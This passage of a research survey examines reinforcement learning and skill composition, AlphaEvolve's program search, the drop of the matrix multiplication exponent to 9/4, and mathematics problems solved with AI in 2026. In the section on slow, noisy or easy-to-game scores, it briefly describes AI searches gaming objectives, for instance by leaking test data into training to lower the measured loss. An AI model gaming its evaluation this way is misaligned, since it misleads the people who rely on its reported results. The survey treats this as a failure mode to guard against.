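This training also helped on longer chains, including chains of functions that had not appeared in the second stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero at both lengths. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers to the two-function problems, a method known as rejection fine-tuning, but accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because imitation copies any bad steps in a correct answer, whereas GRPO discourages steps that appear more often in failed attempts.

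The results at large k also differed. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over its base model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024 tries. On one- and two-function problems, where the base model already did well with many tries, the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues would predict. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a gain on the hard ones.

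Whether this counts as a new skill is debatable. The model had presumably seen a lot of code with nested functions before the experiment, so it may have already learned what nesting means and needed training only to apply it here. Before the second stage, it ignored the nesting in more than half of the three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes were about what a single function does. If training taught it only to apply nesting, it still became able to solve problems it had rarely solved before, even with a thousand tries.

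### Which combinations models learn first

Yuan and colleagues' chains all have the same shape, in which each function acts on the previous function's result. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines different shapes in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

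Park and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 tries, the models then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. In a further test, they removed from training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The base model could write expressions of this form, but rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one. After training on the other forms, the model learned to use the missing ones where they worked. It could already do the arithmetic, so it mainly learned when to use it.

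Models first learned balanced solutions, such as those that combine two of the given numbers, combine the other two, and then combine the results. Solutions that start with a simple step and leave the complicated part for later came last. One example is making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 with 8/(3 − 8/3), where the model has to write "8 divided by" before it has worked out that the other three numbers can make one third. When the smallest model's last operation in a four-number puzzle was division, its answer was right 88% of the time for balanced solutions and 61% for those with the complicated part at the end. For the largest model, the figures were 91% and 80%.

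Formal proofs gave weaker evidence of the same kind. The human-readable plan of a proof can also put the harder of two subproblems first or last. Proofs with the harder part last made up 35% of the examples that a 32-billion-weight prover had learned to imitate, but 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues could not test the prover as it was just before reinforcement learning, so an earlier stage of training may have caused some of the change. If the pattern is general, reinforcement learning may steer models away from plans that produce results only after a long and difficult middle, which are common in research.

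### Making harder problems out of easier ones

Developers can also combine training problems. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed in *Composition-RL* that easy problems become useless as a model improves. When a model trained on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share it solved on every attempt rose from almost zero to over 50% within 50 training steps, then settled around 75%.

Their remedy is to join two problems so that the second depends on the first. For example, the first problem might be to find the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. They then take a second problem that contains the number 1, replace the 1 with Y, and add that Y is 6 less than the first answer. A set of 12,000 problems has about 144 million ordered pairs, so this method can produce more problems than anyone could use.

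Xu and colleagues trained the models on chains of two problems, then tested them on chains of three. They trained the comparison models on the original problems.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary competition problems also improved. The smallest model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 23.3% to 30.5%, and to 37.9% when training moved gradually from single problems to pairs and then triples. Training with two unrelated problems in the same prompt produced a worse model than training on single problems, so the dependence between the problems seems to matter. But these are average accuracies, which don't show whether the base models could have solved the same problems with hundreds of tries. The joined problems also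 state how their parts connect, as do Abreu and colleagues' questions about made-up facts.

### When no complete solution ever appears

Experiments have had mixed results on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to solve chained problems only if the model had already seen some two-part chains in supervised training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that small models can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning once they have learned each skill well enough.

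*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results by measuring, before training, how often a model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each component separately. If complete solutions already appear fairly often, reinforcement learning will mostly make them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model can perform each component but almost never combines them, the outcome depends on whether it happens to produce a complete solution during training. If it lacks a component, it probably needs other training first.

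Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 52817 into 28175 and then 58175. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and the verifier checked every intermediate string as well as the answer. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights learned each operation separately until they could do it almost perfectly. Some copies also received 100 or 300 examples of the operations in combination. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy on a single try before and after reinforcement learning.

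| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Two of the models had mastered every component but still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reinforce. A hundred examples were enough to change that. Gemma seems to be an exception, since it learned despite also solving none of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each before reinforcement learning. But Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. So a score of zero on a test doesn't establish that training will fail.

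Mastering the separate components was not strictly necessary either. Some copies had learned only to move the digit and had seen the addition only within 300 combined examples. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, although beforehand they almost always failed at the addition alone. For Qwen3, the share of problems solved within 64 tries also rose, from 3.3% to 37.6%. Qu therefore concedes that the experiments don't show that measuring the components helps predict the outcome if one already knows how often complete solutions appear.

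He, Li and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models to maintain data structures such as lists and search trees. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting an item, and others practised whole sequences. Practice on single operations helped little with sequences, but practice on sequences improved or at least preserved performance on single operations. One reason is that errors build up over a sequence. Another is that a model meets situations partway through a sequence that seldom arise when it practises one operation at a time.

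The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. On longer tasks of this kind, the scores of models that had practised single operations fell to nearly zero, and those of models trained on whole sequences also declined sharply. He et al. found the same difference in a small trial in which models called software tools, which is closer to what research agents do. But when a task needed a skill the model had not practised, such as working in several dimensions, even training on whole sequences brought only modest gains.

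Models trained with reinforcement learning do worst on problems that need a new kind of solution. OMEGA, whose categories resemble Boden's, reports accuracy near zero in most settings where a familiar strategy no longer works. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could combine skills when writing programs that simulate motion, but still scored near zero on cases that required a different kind of approach. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning alone will teach a model that combines existing skills well to invent new approaches.

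It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier models. The models in these experiments mostly have between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, and their training is short compared with what large AI companies can afford. In the synthetic tasks, the experimenters know all the components and the verifier is never wrong, whereas in real research it may be unclear what the components are. Most of the models also had to answer without outside feedback, which Yue and colleagues suggest may be one cause of the limit they found. A research agent, by contrast, can run an experiment, read the result and change its plan within a single attempt. The requirement that attempts differ in score is more general, because it follows from the training algorithm and not from model size.

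### Where the first successes in research could come from

The third step of the imitation-ceiling argument is therefore too strong as a general claim. Reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any realistic number of tries, mostly by combining things the base model could already do. But reinforcement learning needs some initial success to learn from, and nobody can supply a worked solution to an open research problem.

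Developers have several ways around this. A frontier model has read a huge number of papers that combine known methods, so it may start out closer to Qu's models that had combined examples than to those that had none. Developers can also begin with easier research, for instance by rewarding a model for rediscovering a published result it hasn't seen. Abdulsalam's model worked up to its hardest problems from easier ones in much this way, though it isn't clear how far this approach can take a model beyond what people have already done.

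AI research also has the advantage that many of its scores measure degrees of success. If eight proposed changes to a training method all miss the target, their training losses will still differ, and the algorithm can reinforce the least bad. Program search also relies on graded scores to build on partial success. But these scores reward a change only if it helps immediately. Two changes might each make a model slightly worse but together make it much better. If an AI system proposes each in 1% of its attempts, independently of the other, it will propose both together once in 10,000 attempts. At $1,000 an experiment, the first success would cost about $10 million, and until then training would teach the system to avoid both changes.

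## Algorithms discovered by AI systems

Program search also depends on graded scores, but it usually improves only the programs that the language model writes, not the model's weights. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), which found the 512-point cap set, and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), both work this way.

### How a program search runs

AlphaEvolve starts with a working program, in which people have marked the parts that may change, and an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. It then repeats a loop:

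1. The system picks a program from its store, usually one with a high score, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit, which may borrow from the other programs.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. If the result is promising, it joins the store.

The store also keeps some lower-scoring programs that differ from the best ones, which allows some of the detours that reinforcement learning would discourage.

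FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and typically needed millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of several hundred lines, uses stronger models, and can work with only thousands of samples.

The model recombines existing knowledge when it edits a program. It was trained on a huge amount of code, so it can add a known method that the program lacks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of replacing gradient descent, which improves a solution in small downhill steps, with a quasi-Newton method that converges faster. The model can also merge ideas from the programs in its prompt, and those programs may exist only in the store.

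The score shows which of these combinations work, information the training data lacks. Suppose a program needs five improvements, and the model proposes each in one edit out of 100. It would propose all five together only once in 10 billion tries. If each improvement raises the score on its own and the store keeps it, about 500 tries are enough. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), which introduced the system, describes a similar case in which a program for finding fast ways to multiply matrices improved through 15 successive edits.

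An exact score can replace human examples entirely. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with only wins and losses as a score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, over 40 days of training, the corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for patterns of its own, which top players now study.

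Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and on the geometry problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. One variant always showed the model the original program instead of stored ones, another left out background information, and another used only a small language model. Each did worse than the full system. So building on earlier programs and using a better model both help, at least on these two problems. None of the variants replaced the language model with random edits, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model's knowledge contributes overall.

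### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Matrix multiplication is a good test of such systems because people had worked on it for decades and anyone can check a proposed shortcut exactly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that gives enough multiplications for very large matrices, to within an arbitrarily small margin. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Additions don't affect ω (Quanta Magazine, 2021), so researchers count only multiplications.

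The standard method for multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine, Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that it couldn't be done with fewer, but instead found a method that takes seven. If the first matrix has a and b in its top row, and the second has f and h in its right column, the top-right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h. That is still two multiplications, but each product also helps compute another entry, and this kind of sharing saves one multiplication overall.

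The saving grows with matrix size because one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block as a single number. Doubling the matrix width n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as about n^2.81 instead of n^3. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices this way takes about 282 million multiplications of individual numbers instead of 1.07 billion.

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning but no language model, found a method that needs 47, though only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaEvolve tested 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14.

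These were records for particular small matrix sizes and didn't improve on the best known exponent. Applying the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.792. That is lower than Strassen's 2.807, but Dario Bini and others had already reached 2.7799 in 1979 with a method that doesn't start from an exact shortcut for small matrices.

### Forty years of the laser method

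The table lists some of the main upper bounds on the exponent. The last column gives the factor by which the work grows when n doubles.

| Date | Exponent at most | Method | Cost of doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Standard method | 8 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven products | 7 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method | 5.58 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Laser method, new starting point | 5.19 |
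| 2025 | 2.371339 | Laser method, refined | 5.174 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Same, tuned with AlphaEvolve | 5.174 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI | 4.78 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI | 4.76 |

By 2025, improving the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent had become partly an optimisation problem, because a theorem by Josh Alman and others meant that any valid choice of parameters proves a bound. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) rewrote the calculation to run on machine-learning chips, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. They then had AlphaEvolve edit the program that chooses the parameters, with each edited program starting from the best solution its parent had found.

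Dupont and colleagues lowered the bound by about 0.000097 with their own optimiser, and AlphaEvolve increased the total gain to 0.000162, so people were responsible for about 60% of it. The improvement is tiny, but comparable to most others since 1990. The team expected that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas.

Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the usual starting point, could not give a bound below 2.3078. AlphaEvolve could change how the program searched for parameters, but not the theorem that turned those parameters into a bound. In Boden's terms, this was exploration of a fixed space, so even a perfect search could not have gone beyond its limits.

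### Turning polynomials into matrices

The new ideas came within weeks. OpenAI's bounds came from an unreleased model working on open research problems, rather than from a program search like AlphaEvolve's. According to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model received about 4,000 problems, and each result OpenAI selected used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. The drop in the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, from 2.371177 to 2.25, is about 28 times all earlier progress since 1990.

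The method starts from a shortcut for multiplying polynomials that specialists have known for decades. Multiplying a + bt by c + dt requires ac, bd and ad + bc. Since ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, three multiplications are enough instead of four. In general, polynomials with p and q coefficients take p + q − 1 multiplications instead of pq. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, that is 199 instead of 10,000.

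When one polynomial has a single coefficient, multiplying it by another is also a very simple matrix multiplication, a number times a list. The plan is therefore to break large, cheap polynomial products down into smaller ones until only matrix products are left. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, describe two conversions that do this:

- **Three for one.** Suppose one wants to multiply a polynomial f by two short polynomials. One can place them at opposite ends of a single long polynomial, so that their products with f land in separate places and don't mix. The gap between them has room for a third product, of a slightly different kind.
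- **One longer, one shorter.** Two multiplications of f by polynomials of equal length can do the work of one by a slightly longer polynomial and one by a slightly shorter one.

The resulting matrix products share some of their numbers, which had been an obstacle since the 1980s. The same label can index a row in one product and a column in another, so the products don't fit together as blocks of a larger one. Strassen's laser method avoids this conflict by discarding products until no two of those left share any numbers, which wastes much of the structure.

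*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) identifies the new step as a proof that the products can be fitted together after all, with an overhead that becomes negligible when there are enough of them. Li calls this the untwisting lemma. Strassen's original example from 1986, which has an adjustable size q, shows its effect. The laser method gives 4·q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. With q = 5, 5^ω is at most 54, so ω is at most 2.479. If the products fit together, the 4 becomes 2^ω. With q = 3, 6^ω is then at most 64, so ω is at most 2.322, which is lower than every earlier record.

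The polynomial conversions lower the bound further. The volume of a matrix product is the number of multiplications in the standard method, which is N³ for two N-by-N matrices. Since that product needs only about N^ω multiplications, a product of volume V needs about V^(ω/3). In Li's version of the proof, lengthening one of two equally long polynomials by 1% adds at least about two-thirds of 1% to the volume their product can yield. Lengthening both adds at least about four-thirds of 1%, so two polynomials with p coefficients each yield a volume of at least p^(4/3). Multiplying the polynomials takes only 2p − 1 multiplications, so p^(4ω/9) can't grow faster than p. Therefore 4ω/9 is at most 1, and ω is at most 9/4.

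### How much of the method was already known

Most parts of the 9/4 proof already existed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in OpenAI's October release, lists five that the proof reused. They include Bini's interpolation, Strassen's theory for comparing calculations at large scale, and the Clebsch–Gordan sequence, a piece of classical algebra that physicists know from combining angular momenta.

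Even the untwisting lemma has a proof made largely of known parts. It adds a polynomial multiplication as a helper, applies a lopsided version of the laser method, and then cancels the helper. This works because the helper can be reused over many repetitions with almost no extra computation. Li compares it to a catalyst. Adding this familiar part to a familiar method puts the argument outside the framework in which Ambainis and others proved their limit of 2.3078. Decades of refinement within that framework could not have passed the limit.

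Even so, the step wasn't easy. In the spring of 2026 Li had independently conjectured the lemma and knew it would give 2.322, but couldn't prove it despite several attempts, computer experiments and help from AI models. So at least one specialist had the right target and most of the relevant knowledge, and still didn't find the combination. That makes this case much better evidence for research beyond the human record than Swanson's fish oil case. Li regards the lemma as the main conceptual breakthrough, and the 9/4 bound as the outcome of a careful search for good examples to apply it to.

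Li also calls the attribution in OpenAI's preprints poor. Outsiders therefore had to work out which ideas came from earlier work, and nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the model recalled a technique or rediscovered it.

### Outside proofs and a matching lower bound

Specialists soon produced their own proofs. By 22 October, Amanov and colleagues had extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also showed that combining the proof's ingredients under its own rules cannot give an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, added an explicit algorithm, which the original proof lacked. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites another version, by Filmus, with a proof in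 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised the three-for-one conversion so that c multiplications do the work of c + 2. The exponent then comes arbitrarily close to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 when c is 10, which already beats the record from August. It falls to about 2.261 when c is 100 and approaches 9/4 as c grows further. The algorithm is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous. Pass credits an OpenAI model with extensive help in studying the original proof and exploring constructions, but claims credit for the main ideas of the new proof. An AI system called Aristotle then wrote about 3,600 lines of Lean for the new proof in a single run.

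On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument, which assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. The algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem. By this argument the exponent is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected 2. OpenAI states that it has formalised the exponent in Lean for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but don't divide. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division leaves the exponent unchanged over any infinite field.

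The lower bound links matrix multiplication to sorting and testing for duplicates, which have no obvious connection with it. If the proof is right, having many ideas to combine doesn't guarantee further progress, because no recombination could bring the exponent below 9/4. People could still look for methods with less fixed overhead.

### Gains in Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve on problems with more immediate value. Novikov and colleagues report that a rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a core routine for training Google's language model, Gemini, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It sped up a widely used routine for running transformers by 32%. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, although software used later in Google's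 design process independently made the same improvement.

The difference between 23% and 1% is typical of such work, because a faster routine speeds up only the part of training that uses it. Still, saving 1% of a very expensive training run is worth a lot, and skilled engineers had already worked on these problems.

### When scores are slow, noisy or easy to game

In all these cases, a computer could evaluate the result with little effort relative to its value. It can expand the products in a multiplication method and compare them with the right answer, time a routine on a real chip, or replay a scheduling rule on past workloads. When results are this easy to evaluate, a system that mostly combines known techniques can beat the human record, but results in much of AI research are harder to evaluate.

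Tests can be slow. Dupont and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to score each program. At that rate, 30 GPUs would take a week to score 1,000 programs and 19 years to score a million, as many as in the cap set search. If each test occupied a whole cluster for a week, 1,000 tests would also take 19 years.

Noise is a problem because a search selects for it. Two training runs with the same method can end with slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. Suppose a system tries 100 changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the best result. If the noise follows a normal curve, that change will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original method. Averaging four runs of each test halves the noise but takes four times as much compute.

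A search can also find ways to raise the score without doing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose. They argue that the same optimisation produces both exploits and discoveries, and that precise objectives and rigorous checking help steer it towards discoveries. A multiplication method can be checked exactly, which leaves little to exploit. A training method is harder to protect, because a program could lower its measured loss by letting test data into the training set, and the evaluator would count this as a major improvement.

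## Mathematical problems solved by AI and what the solutions were made of

Pure mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, because a proof checker always returns the same result for the same proof. AI systems have also advanced faster in mathematics than in other sciences, so there are now enough finished proofs to examine what they consist of.

### From literature searches to the Riemann hypothesis

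In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had actually found published solutions that the keeper of a website about these problems had missed. New solutions followed within months. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* mentions an amateur who solved an Erdős problem in spring 2026 using only a GPT-5.4 Pro subscription. After that, AI systems began to solve much more famous problems.

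| 2026 | Problem | Outcome | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample | OpenAI |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with AI |
| August | Non-sofic groups, multicolour Ramsey numbers and eight others | Mixed | OpenAI |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Counterexample | OpenAI |
| October | 372 problems in one release | Mostly proofs | OpenAI |
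| October | Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures | Proof | OpenAI |
| November | Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | Counterexample | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Proof | Alpöge, with Anthropic's model Claude |

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous problems solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 had been solved by the end of November, all with AI.

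### Number fields and the unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, such as the one 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Choosing a distance of √325 instead raises the 12 to 24, and √1105 raises it to 32. On larger and larger grids, the number of points at the best distance grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that a similar limit applies to every arrangement, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

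In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, which starts from the fact that the partners in the grid come from factorisation. With points treated as complex numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5. This number has absolute value 1, so adding it to a point moves the point exactly one unit. A prime like 5 supplies only one such pair of factors among the complex whole numbers, but in larger number systems, called number fields, a single prime can supply f pairs. If each pair allows k + 1 choices, there can be about (k + 1)^f different steps of length one.

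Two things could cancel this gain. Numbers in a field may factor in more than one way, which reduces the number of usable choices, and the field's whole numbers may be spread too thinly. But work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s provides infinite towers of larger and larger fields in which both losses stay too small to cancel the gain. The numbers of points and pairs then both grow exponentially with f. For example, if there were 10^f points and 12^f pairs, n points would give about n^1.079 pairs for every f, because 1.079 is about log 12 / log 10. The simplified proof gives a much smaller exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

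Most of the parts were already known. Coding theorists and people who study how densely spheres can pack had used the same towers for decades. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar trick with factors for a different purpose, and others had counted numbers of absolute value 1 within a single fixed field. Alon and colleagues describe letting the field grow without limit as new, along with the two central lemmas in their version. One lemma produces many unit steps, and the other turns them into points in the plane.

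High-dimensional lattices are a natural tool for codes and sphere packings, which involve many dimensions, but much less so for a question about the plane. Most experts also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to search hard for a counterexample. Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so lack of attention does not explain why it stayed open for 80 years.

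People supplied the question and the published theory, but apparently not the idea of combining them. The model's reasoning includes the remark that "number fields deserve a closer look." The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model's execution was less impressive than its choice of tools. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough where the model had used many, and Alon and colleagues call that part of the original argument unnecessarily subtle. Even so, Kucharski quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians, as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

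### A non-sofic group from a neglected theory

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of finitely many items can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are an example. There are infinitely many of them, but shifting a million items around a circle imitates their addition, since shifting by two places and then by three is the same as shifting by five. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether every group is sofic. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI circulated a construction of a non-sofic group.

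In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Andreas Thom (2026) writes that the crucial step of the construction relies on Gábor Kun's work on decomposing networks into highly connected pieces and on a theory that Kun and Thom published in 2019 about operations that commute with a given set of others. Thom had always hoped this theory would have an important application but hadn't found the right setting, and the model did. He calls this use of the theory "really clever" and adds that the short proof of the crucial step requires no new techniques.

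Kun and Thom's theory already belonged to the study of sofic groups, so this combination, unlike the unit distance proof, didn't need to connect distant areas of mathematics. Specialists may have overlooked it because they saw more promise in an approach through quantum games, which had already settled two related problems. A measure such as atypicality would probably miss a combination like this one.

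OpenAI's announcement originally said there had been no progress on the problem for a decade, though the proof depends on the 2019 paper. The company changed the wording after Thom objected. Thom also asked whether the model had benefited from unpublished ideas, because he and a colleague had been discussing extensions of the theory with ChatGPT for months. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied, "that did not happen." Thom accepts that the model could have found its proof from the published papers alone.

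### Two breakdowns of the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could prove whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. The proof gives a flow whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time while a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

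Allowing a force makes the problem easier because one can choose a flow that breaks down and then use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. The hard part is choosing a flow for which the force stays smooth right up to the breakdown. The November result by Buckmaster and Alpöge is stronger because it uses no force and so lacks this freedom. Williams (2026) remarks in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the result would have been huge news if Alpöge hadn't announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

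The ideas these two proofs combine are harder to identify than those in the other cases. Alpöge became convinced that Navier–Stokes would be solved after seeing the Monge–Ampère equation handled accurately in connection with another AI result. That suggests existing skills with such equations carried over, but it doesn't identify the ideas the proofs combined. Navier–Stokes is therefore good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems in analysis, but weak evidence about recombination.

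The human contribution to OpenAI's result is also in dispute. According to Thom, OpenAI said it had accessed no specific user data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom considers Sellke's earlier denial materially misleading in light of this answer. If models are trained on researchers' unpublished ideas in this way, some of their apparent discoveries may partly imitate work in progress.

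### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly √x. For x = 10^16 that is about 10^8, whereas a zero with real part close to 7/8 would allow errors of around 10^14. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians had only been able to exclude zeros from a thin region next to real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows.

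Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. **A bound from arithmetic.** A certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout some intervals, and one can find such intervals as far out as one likes.
2. **A contradiction from analysis.** A zero with real part 0.7 would force the sum up to roughly x^0.7 in such intervals, which the bound rules out. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2.
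3. **A reflection.** The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

The analysis and the reflection are well understood, so nearly all the difficulty is in the bound. The bound comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point being counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions. If it vanishes ten times at each point of a set, the set has at most 100 points.

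This doesn't carry over directly to the primes, because detecting a repeated zero involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The proof replaces repetition with a chain of theta lifts, each playing the role of one repetition. A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. The bound also uses Galois representations and results related to Iwasawa theory, both established parts of number theory.

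Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge, who admits to little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses. One starting point came from another AI system, in an argument from OpenAI's 6 October release that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without the repetition. Alpöge dates the first step of the project to that day, and the proof was finished on 16 November.

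According to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt in August but found a new result about the zeros along the way. The published paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

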